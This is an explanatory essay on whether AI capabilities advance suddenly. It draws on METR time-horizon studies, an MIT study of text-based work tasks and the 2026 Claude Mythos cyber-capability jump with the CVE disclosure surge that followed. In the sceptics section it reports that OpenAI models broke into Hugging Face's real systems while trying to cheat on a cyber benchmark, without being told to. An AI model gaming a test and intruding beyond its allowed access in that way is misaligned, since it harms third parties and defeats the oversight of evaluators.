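Chess programs used to improve by about 57 points a year. At that rate, they would take 37 years to cross the 2,100 points between a beginner and the best human. If the best human were only 100 points better than a beginner, the same programs would cross the gap in less than two years. Progress is equally steady in both cases, so how sudden the crossing seems depends on the size of the gap between human players.

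Some people argue that AI's economic value will leap when AI goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, so "competing with humans" is not a single point, and that how a machine compares with a person varies by task. It would reconsider if the human range proved very narrow on some important mental ability. AI took a long time to cross the human range in chess and Go, which supports this reply. But AI can cross even a wide range quickly if progress is fast enough. On GPQA, it went from well below experts to well above them in about a year. A firm choosing between AI and experts would have noticed much the same thing whether the cause was a narrow range or fast progress.

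### Releases

Developers train and test a model for months before the public can use it, so outsiders see sudden jumps even though the developer may see gradual improvement. At the ECI's recent pace, a company that releases a model every six months will add about seven points each time, and one that waits a year will add 14. On a test where scores climb steeply, such as ARC-AGI, the longer gap can make steady progress look like a sudden change from failing to passing.

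Such a step appears only to outsiders, and it isn't a jump by AI Impacts' formula. The release would be ahead of the public trend only if the developer's internal models had been improving faster than everyone else's published ones.

Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues could test only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A curve drawn through so few points will look steep wherever the ability appears.

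Developers can test saved copies of a model during training, but they may still be surprised. Barez and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which models began to continue repeated sequences correctly within a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A safety test run just before such a window would give little assurance about the finished model.

### Is general AI especially prone to jumps?

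The usual argument for continuity is that most technologies combine many small innovations, and people can build a somewhat worse version without some of them. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows in several ways and improved over centuries. Powered flight arrived more abruptly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because an aeroplane cannot fly at all until its wings, engine and controls are all adequate.

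By early 2018 AI Impacts had reviewed the arguments that a large jump is more likely for AGI than for other technologies. Such jumps are extremely rare across all technologies, and it found none of the arguments convincing, though it considered the question open. Besides feedback from AI doing AI research, the main arguments concern a single algorithm, human evolution, uneven skills and copying.

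If intelligence rests on one simple idea, researchers might find it in a single step and make a large jump. AI Impacts replies that large jumps are rare, even though people have invented many simple things. If researchers already have the idea and lack only hardware, progress would normally be continuous. The later history of language models looks more like this second case, since PaLM's success on the word-meaning test came mainly from scale and the ECI has risen fairly evenly. Individual abilities could still appear suddenly during this steady progress.

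The argument from evolution is that humans achieve vastly more than other apes despite being close relatives, so a small improvement near the human level might bring enormous gains. But evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, and AI Impacts suggests that human success may come more from language and shared knowledge than from better individual brains. A developer who aimed directly at science and engineering could probably build something with a chimpanzee's brain that was somewhat worse at them than a human.

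The uneven-skills argument resembles the bottleneck mechanism. A machine can replace a person only when its weakest skill is good enough, and by then its other skills may be far better than the person's. A self-driving car that is safe in every situation might notice bicycles much more reliably than any driver, so cyclists' safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. AI Impacts answers that the same reasoning would predict a large jump whenever one kind of process replaces another, but such replacements are common and large jumps are not. People can also use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill, since a human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that cannot drive safely.

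The copying argument for a sudden jump is that a finished AI system is cheap to duplicate, so the first one could soon become millions. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump that has another cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one. This reply is persuasive as long as slightly worse software is only slightly less useful. But on a task of fifty dependent steps, two systems with similar abilities at each step can have very different success rates, such as 0.5% and 60%. Copying the better system would then spread a large practical change very quickly.

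Most of these replies depend on the inference that the supposed cause of a jump must be weak, because it is found in many technologies and large jumps are rare. This pattern is good evidence against an advance worth ten or more years of earlier progress, but much weaker evidence against the smaller advances that can matter in AI.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Some early signs of a new ability appear inside a model before its behaviour changes, but Barez and colleagues note that researchers have nearly always found them only after the model gained the ability, by going back through its saved copies. Snell and colleagues describe one exception, in which they trained small models further on a target task to bring out an ability earlier than usual. They could use how much earlier it appeared to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have it.

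*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports advance predictions of when "induction heads", the parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern, would form in individual training runs. The study also tested for false alarms, using runs in which the ability could not develop. In ten such runs on simple artificial languages, one warning sign gave no false alarms. On a language designed to trigger false alarms, the same sign gave one in all ten runs, while a combination of signs gave none. These results are promising, but they cover one well-understood mechanism and are still far from predicting when a large model will be able to do something dangerous.

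| Mechanism | Expected signature in data | Could earlier measurement have given warning? |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | The pass rate leaps while partial credit rises smoothly | Usually, with partial credit and enough questions; if training runs split into two clusters, only as a probability |
| Many dependent steps | Success spreads from short tasks to long ones as errors per step fall | Yes, from error rates and repair rates on shorter tasks |
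| Last bottleneck | A whole workflow improves when one component does, with the others already strong | Partly: tests of components can identify the weak one, but not the date of a solution |
| New method or resource | Models that use it leave the old trend, and other models stay on it | Sometimes, from a developer's early trials, though small models can mislead |
| Narrow human range | AI passes beginners and experts in quick succession on an unbroken trend | Yes, by extending the trend and testing people of different skill |
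| Discrete releases | Public results rise in steps on release dates, with a smoother curve in internal tests | Often for the developer; for outsiders, only with access before release |

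## Does ability at text-based work rise in jumps or across the board?

A sharp rise on one test doesn't show how AI's ability changes across a whole range of jobs. AI might become able to do one group of tasks after another, each quite suddenly, or it might get a little better at nearly everything each year. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT's FutureTech research group looked for both patterns in more than 6,000 tasks from American working life.

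Whether ability rises in jumps or across the board depends on how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the curve is steep, AI nearly always completes tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails at longer ones. A modest improvement then moves that boundary, and AI quickly goes from failing to succeeding at the tasks just beyond it. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If the curve is almost flat, AI does only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones, and the same improvement adds a few percentage points at every length. They call this a rising tide, though the tide can still rise quickly. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens compares the two to standing on a beach, where a wave suddenly knocks a few people over but a tide rises around everyone.

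### How workers rated the answers

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. From 18,786 tasks, GPT-4 selected the 11,768 on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short, concrete cases of these tasks that included all the necessary information. One five-minute case is to write three restaurant bills that split a party's food and drinks correctly and tax alcohol separately. A week-long case is to design a nine-month training programme for future managers at a manufacturing firm. The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 cases from 6,648 tasks.

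The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated them, without knowing that AI had written them. Each person rated five models' answers to the same case and estimated how long the work would take a person. The scale runs from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would probably see the answer:

- 1 to 3: the answer needs substantial or complete rework.
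- 4 to 6: the answer is useful after editing.
- 7: the answer is usable without edits and meets the minimum requirements.
- 8: the answer is as good as an average worker's.
- 9: the answer is better than an average worker's.

Mertens and colleagues discarded about 43% of the data they first collected, mostly because responses were careless or implausible. After replacing it, they had 60,845 ratings. The answers scored at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 in 49.7%, and 9 in 27%. These figures include small and old models. If a score of at least 7 counts as success, each quarter's leading models succeeded on about 60% of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

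For all 41 models together, the success-duration curve is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(task length in minutes)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Log-odds of zero therefore mean a 50% chance. To turn log-odds back into a probability:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

| Task length | Log-odds | Predicted success |
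|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.75 | 68% |
| 100 minutes | 0.48 | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 0.21 | 55% |

The equation fits the data only if time is measured in minutes. For the median case, which took 165 minutes, it predicts 60%, the same as the observed average. With time in hours, it would predict 71%.

Making a task a hundred times as long thus lowers the success rate by only 13 points. The curve also kept its shape as models improved. On the fitted curves, models released in 2025 scored about 8 points higher than earlier ones on ten-minute tasks and about 9 points higher on 1,000-minute tasks. By contrast, models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by about 10 points on ten-minute tasks but by only 6 on 1,000-minute tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine their parts.

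### METR's steeper curve

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found a much steeper curve for software and research tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out a certain type of file from four file names, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and AI agents then tried the same tasks. A program scored every result, and the researchers converted the scores to success or failure.

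From these results they calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. They fitted this equation:

log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the model succeeds half the time. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on average.

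A model with a 110-minute horizon completes tasks of that length only half the time, so it can't reliably do two-hour jobs. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter. That gap implies a slope of about −2 for each tenfold increase in length. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the curve from METR's data and got −1.08, which is still four times as steep as their own curve. The table shows what these slopes mean for tasks much shorter or longer than a model's horizon.

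| Slope per tenfold increase in length | Success at a tenth of that length | Success at ten times that length |
|---|---|---|
| −0.27 (text-based work, Mertens and colleagues) | 57% | 43% |
| −1.08 (METR's tasks, re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues) | 75% | 25% |
| −2 (implied by METR's 50% and 80% horizons) | 88% | 12% |

If the horizon grew tenfold, success on a task in the right-hand column would rise to 50%, a gain of 7 points on the flattest curve and 38 on the steepest.

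METR's horizons have since grown faster and become harder to measure. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, made up of 157 longer software and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering problems and 66 software actions of under a minute (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). Using this set, METR (2026) calculated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR also changed its testing software, and together the two changes lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and warned that modelling choices affect the results more as models approach the limit of the tasks. More recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months.

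The latest usable measurement in METR's regularly updated tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is from May 2026 and puts the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tracker's set of tasks.

The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to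 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still grew exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

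### The same progress can look slow or fast

Mertens and colleagues report two speeds for the same models. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, which sounds gradual. Yet the length of task that models could complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. Both numbers come from one equation, and the flat curve explains the difference:

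doubling time in years = slope × log₁₀(2) ÷ yearly gain in log-odds

For the leading models, the slope was 0.308 (ignoring the minus sign) and the log-odds rose by 0.411 a year. The doubling time is therefore 0.308 × 0.301 ÷ 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. With METR's slope of 1.08, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of 9.5 months. The flatter slope gives a shorter doubling time because a slightly higher success rate is then enough to reach much longer tasks.

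The success rate on a given task rises faster in METR's trend than in the trend for text-based tasks. With a doubling every four months and a slope of 1.08, the log-odds of success rise by almost 1 a year, so a model family that completed a task half the time would complete it 73% of the time a year later. At the pace of the text-based tasks, it would complete it 60% of the time.

A flat curve also makes the time horizon a poor summary of ability. For the leading models of the third quarter of 2025, the equation predicts 60% success on tasks of about 67 hours, 70% on tasks of two and a half hours, and 80% only on tasks of about three minutes. The same models' time horizon is therefore more than a working week if a company can accept four failures in ten, but only long enough to write a short email if it can accept no more than two. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the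 change in success rates for this reason.

Their results for higher-quality work depend on the measure. The failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve when a score of 7 counted as success, and 3.2 to 4.5 years when only a 9 did, so progress towards superior work was slower by that measure. But task length doubled faster for superior work, every 1.6 months compared with 2.7.

### Why the two curves differ

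METR's data include tasks of a few seconds, which models almost always get right, and these could make the curve steeper. Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data and still found a slope of −0.99. They also fitted a separate curve for each model in their own study, in case averaging over models had flattened the result. Few of those curves were much steeper, and none was nearly as steep as METR's.

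Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the curve too, because raters would record some short tasks as long and some long ones as short. To turn a true slope of −1.08 into −0.27, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. Kwa and colleagues did find differences that large in software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a program as its maintainers did. But that was mostly because the maintainers already knew the program, whereas the raters had the whole case in front of them. Estimation error probably explains some, but not most, of the difference in slope.

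The subject matter doesn't explain it either. In computer and mathematical occupations, the text-based study found a slope of −0.29, about the same as for all jobs together. The kind of task is a more likely explanation. In the text-based study, models wrote one answer from information they already had, and a person decided whether it was good enough. METR's agents had to carry out a series of dependent actions, where one error can ruin the result, and then pass an automatic check. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) likewise suggests that agents have more trouble with long sequences of actions than with individual steps.

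OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) fits this explanation. It estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real tasks from its researchers' work without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the typical task in the longer group takes twice as long as in the shorter group, the slope was about −2.3 in March and −1.5 in October, much closer to METR's than to the text-based study's. These are a company's estimates of its own systems, and the longer tasks may differ from the shorter ones in ways other than length.

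The same figures are evidence against reading METR's horizons directly as ability at real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over the messier tasks of ordinary work. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should complete tasks of four to eight hours well over half the time, but OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of them. Naam adds that the length of task these agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length, though their success rate on messier tasks rose about as fast as on less messy ones.

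### What the flat curve could be hiding

The text-based study selected tasks that suit language models, so its 60% is not a success rate for work in general. GPT-4 screened out more than a third of O*NET's tasks, and GPT-5 rewrote any case that needed outside information or an action such as sending an email. Much of the difficulty in real jobs is finding that information and dealing with other people. GPT-5 also wrote the cases and was one of the models tested on them, which may have given it some advantage.

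The 700-word limit may have affected the slope. Mertens and colleagues point out that it could have hurt the answers to long tasks, which would make the true curve even flatter. But it could also have made long tasks easier. A week spent designing a training programme normally includes interviews, budgets and several drafts, while the models only had to briefly describe the finished design. If GPT-5 removed more of the work from long tasks than from short ones when it turned them into written cases, the true curve for such work is steeper than the study shows.

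"Minimally sufficient" is also a low standard for some work. A manager might accept a status report that scores 7, but a client may not accept a contract of that quality. Stricter standards lowered the success rates, but the curve was as flat or flatter, so the choice of standard affects the measured level of ability much more than the shape of progress.

A more serious objection is that averages can hide jumps in single tasks. Suppose average success rises from 60% to 70%. Every task may have become 10 points more likely to succeed, or one task in ten may have gone from certain failure to certain success. If the tasks that jumped were spread evenly over short and long work, both histories would produce the same curve, but workers who did those tasks would still experience a crashing wave. The study had answers from only five of its 41 models for each case, too few to follow a single task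 from one generation of models to the next. It is therefore good evidence that AI doesn't advance through text-based work in order of task length, but much weaker evidence that AI improves gradually at individual tasks.

The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so it also can't show whether agents released since then have changed the pattern.

### Differences between occupations

Results by job family, O*NET's term for a group of related occupations, provide a partial check for hidden jumps. If AI had suddenly mastered the work of one family, that family should stand out. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most families, with a few exceptions. A sudden advance across a whole occupation is therefore unlikely to have happened in the period studied, though one could still have happened in a single task.

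| Job family | Success rate | Slope per tenfold increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | −0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | −0.14 |
| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | −0.34 |
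| Legal | 49.8% | 0.07 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The study left out physical work, so the high score for installation and repair covers only the written part of these jobs. The legal result is based on 600 ratings, compared with 5,755 for computer and mathematical work, and its slope is very uncertain.

The success rates of OpenAI's agents vary more widely within a single company, so a job title is only a rough guide to what AI can do in that job. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they also succeeded at 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure.

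### The projection to 2030

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the leading models to succeed at most of the study's tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They project success rates of 85% to 96% for answers as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for better answers.

The projection adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success each year, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. In spring 2024, the leading models had a 57% chance of success on a task of median length, or odds of 1.3 to 1. By the start of 2030, the odds would be nearly 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. At that rate, someone who gave AI a hundred such tasks would still have to find and fix about seven unusable answers. Gains in percentage points shrink as success approaches 100%, so on the same trend, models might not reach near-perfect success rates at average-worker quality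 until about 2035.

The projection assumes that the curve keeps its shape and that progress continues at the rate of 2024 and 2025. Mertens and colleagues regard it as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may become too expensive and improvements in algorithms may slow. If the yearly gain halved after the third quarter of 2025, success on the median task would reach about 85% in 2030 instead of 93%. But the projection is an upper bound only if progress doesn't speed up, and OpenAI reports gains for 2026 that were several times faster in log-odds, though on different and harder work. The projection covers only what models can do with a fully described task, not how many employers will use them or what will happen to jobs.

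## How abrupt was the 2026 advance in cyber capability, and what followed?

A sharp advance in AI and its effects are easiest to follow in computer security, because both left dated records. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was exceptionally good at security work. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before anyone else had a similar model.

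Finding a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, takes a different skill from writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. Attackers need both skills, but defenders can repair a flaw without exploiting it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on each skill and found a clear jump only in writing exploits.

### From two working exploits to 181

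Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox web browser, which Mozilla then fixed. When Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. Conditions differed between the two tests, so the counts are only a rough measure of the improvement.

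In another test, which gives a closer comparison, Anthropic runs each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst failure it causes from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 1 at least 150 times, level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once, and it never went higher. Mythos caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten fully updated programs. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically for these skills and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

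The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided outside evidence in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten runs, and no earlier model had completed it. With only ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In later tests, Mythos completed the same attack in six of ten runs. It also completed AISI's second simulation, which involves industrial equipment, in three of ten runs, after failing to complete it in the first evaluation. By May, AISI had revised its estimate of how quickly the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling, and the newest models were ahead of its trend.

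### Seven months ahead of trend

To measure the jump, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI. Scores on this index had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

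Mythos was close to trend on the general ECI, though that index can miss a jump in a single field. No recent record on the index came more than about a month and a half ahead of trend, so even the low end of the cyber estimate is an unusually large lead for a recent AI model. It is still far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

The cyber index also has weaknesses. Most of its benchmarks test exploit writing, and only one is explicitly about defence. Several rely on results that AI companies published about their own models. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on some tests. For example, it assumed that only 65% of the flaws in one set of 898 could be exploited, though it reports that other reasonable assumptions made little difference.

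Some early comparisons found Mythos no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger version in April. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so two models could score about the same even if one was much better. The gap became clear on newer, harder tests.

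### How seven months can turn failure into success

A modest-sounding lead of seven months is compatible with a rise from two exploits to 181 because an exploit usually requires many correct steps in a row. A small gain at each step can therefore greatly raise the chance of completing all of them.

Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, and an earlier model gets each step right 77% of the time. It will complete the exploit about once in 200 attempts. Suppose also that success at each step rises with capability as steeply as it does on ARC-AGI, and that capability grows at the general ECI's pace of 14 points a year. Each month of progress then adds about 0.24 to the log-odds of success at each step. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos, so a successor on trend would have two months of progress over it, and one seven months ahead of trend would have nine.

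| Model | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 77.0% | 0.5% |
| Successor two months later, on trend | 84.4% | 3% |
| Successor two months later, seven months ahead of trend | 96.6% | 50% |

The number of steps and the starting rate are invented, and the cyber index has its own scale, so the example shows only how the mechanism works. With these numbers, the new model would have failed almost every time if progress had been ordinary, and the extra seven months of progress raise its success rate to 50%.

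AISI's simulation shows the same effect in real data. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and Mythos completed 22, a 38% improvement, but complete runs went from none to three in ten. If every step were equally hard, a model would need to get 96.3% of steps right to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% to finish six in ten. Someone who counted only complete runs would have seen a new ability appear suddenly, although the average number of steps completed had given some warning.

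Exploit writing was also the last bottleneck in this work. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all were genuine. The missing skill was therefore known in advance, but outsiders could not tell when a model would acquire it.

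### What the sceptics get right

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that test results carry over to real attacks. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the tests did not penalise models for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

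An incident in July weakened this objection. Epoch AI (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The target was a real company's systems rather than a simulation, although this is only one case and the models were newer than Mythos.

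The sceptics' case is stronger on finding flaws. A start-up called AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that small models could have found these flaws. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, provides a better test because its maintainers had already checked its code with several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

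Mozilla's results suggest a more abrupt advance. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But Glasswing's partners received up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an earlier model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In one of Anthropic's searches, a thousand runs on a single operating system found several dozen problems, including one that was 27 years old, but cost almost $20,000, more than most volunteer projects could have paid.

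Epoch AI concludes that Mythos is comparable to an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. In its view, Mythos's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. These improvements matter a great deal because people have to check every report before anyone repairs anything.

### Disclosed flaws reached four times the previous year's level

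A publicly reported software flaw usually receives a numbered record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), updated on 21 November, counts these records by month of publication.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 as a multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1.0 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 1.5 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,650 | 1.4 |
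| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 2.1 |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 3.5 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,004 | 4.0 |

Mythos arrived in one release, but its effect on disclosures of flaws built up over months. Disclosures were already well above the previous year's level in March, perhaps partly because Anthropic was using Mythos before announcing it. They fell slightly in April and then rose every month until October. Some delay is normal because people who find a flaw usually keep it private for 90 days or until a repair is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

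Growth has since slowed. The daily rate rose 26% from August to September, 10% from September to October, and 5% from October to the first three weeks of November.

Flaws rated high or critical made up 50% of October's disclosures, up from 41% a year earlier. Established organisations are also reporting more of them. Epoch AI found that 21 such organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, published about 1,550 high and critical flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with the monthly record of about 490 before Mythos.

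Databases disagree about the totals, as these counts show.

| Count | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 47,801 | 100,928 by 21 November |
| CVE.ICU, a public tracker | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| VulnCheck, a security company | not given | 100,222 by 13 November |
| NDTV, an Indian broadcaster | about 45,000 | over 84,000 by early November |

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, compares the tracker's count with VulnCheck's and finds that the difference does not change the overall picture. The counts probably differ because the databases include different records and date them differently. For October, IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) cites a count of nearly 17,500 from the US national database, about 3% more than Epoch AI's and again about four times the previous year's figure. Google's figures rise from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, while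 Epoch AI's nearly triple over the same months. Growth rates are therefore reliable only within one database, but in every full-year comparison the 2026 count is at least roughly double the 2025 count.

### How much of the rise comes from more searching?

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching, but the records can't confirm this directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, about 3% of the flaws Epoch AI counted in those months. That share is certainly too low, because CVE records have no standard label for AI and, as Google's researchers point out in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), large online services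 often fix flaws that AI finds without requesting a CVE number.

Part of the rise in recorded vulnerabilities comes from changes in record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that GitHub and VulnCheck expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws to the records. More software also exists, and some open-source projects are receiving their first serious security checks. Automated numbering inflates the totals too. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) relays Google's example of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which received about 5,000 entries between January 2025 and August 2026. Google saw no attacks that used any of these flaws before a fix was available.

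Before Mythos, the central forecast from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) was about 59,000 disclosures for 2026, up from the 49,972 it counted in 2025. By 21 November, Epoch AI's total was about 42,000 above that forecast. If disclosures continue at November's pace, the year will end with about 124,000. But Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that FIRST had already given a 10% chance to more than 118,000, partly because of new technology.

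More searching and better AI overlap as explanations for the surge, because people search more when AI makes searching cheaper. Separating the two matters mainly for judging Mythos itself. Much of the searching was done by other organisations using other models, so Mythos alone could explain only part of the surge, even if AI in general explains most of it. Measuring Mythos's share would require giving an older model the same budget to search the same software.

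### Record patches, and some breakages

Software companies responded with far more patches, the updates that repair flaws. NDTV (2026) collected these totals.

| Company or product | Fixes in all of 2025 | Fixes in 2026 by about the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, on computers | 270 | 3,686 |
| Microsoft, flaws that users must install updates to fix | 1,209 | 4,265 |
| Oracle | 1,379 | 3,561 |

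In October, Microsoft fixed more flaws than in any full year before 2026. Large companies could keep up partly because they were finding the flaws themselves. Google's own staff and tools had found 401 of the 433 flaws it repaired in one Chrome update in July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

Patches can also break things. Within about a week in November, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple all had outages. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reporting that suggests the rush to patch was a cause. The chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, also told analysts that unintended consequences of patching and changing settings had partly caused recent outages. The link is plausible but not yet well established, because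 neither source shows which patch caused which failure, and Palo Alto Networks sells products to organisations with this problem.

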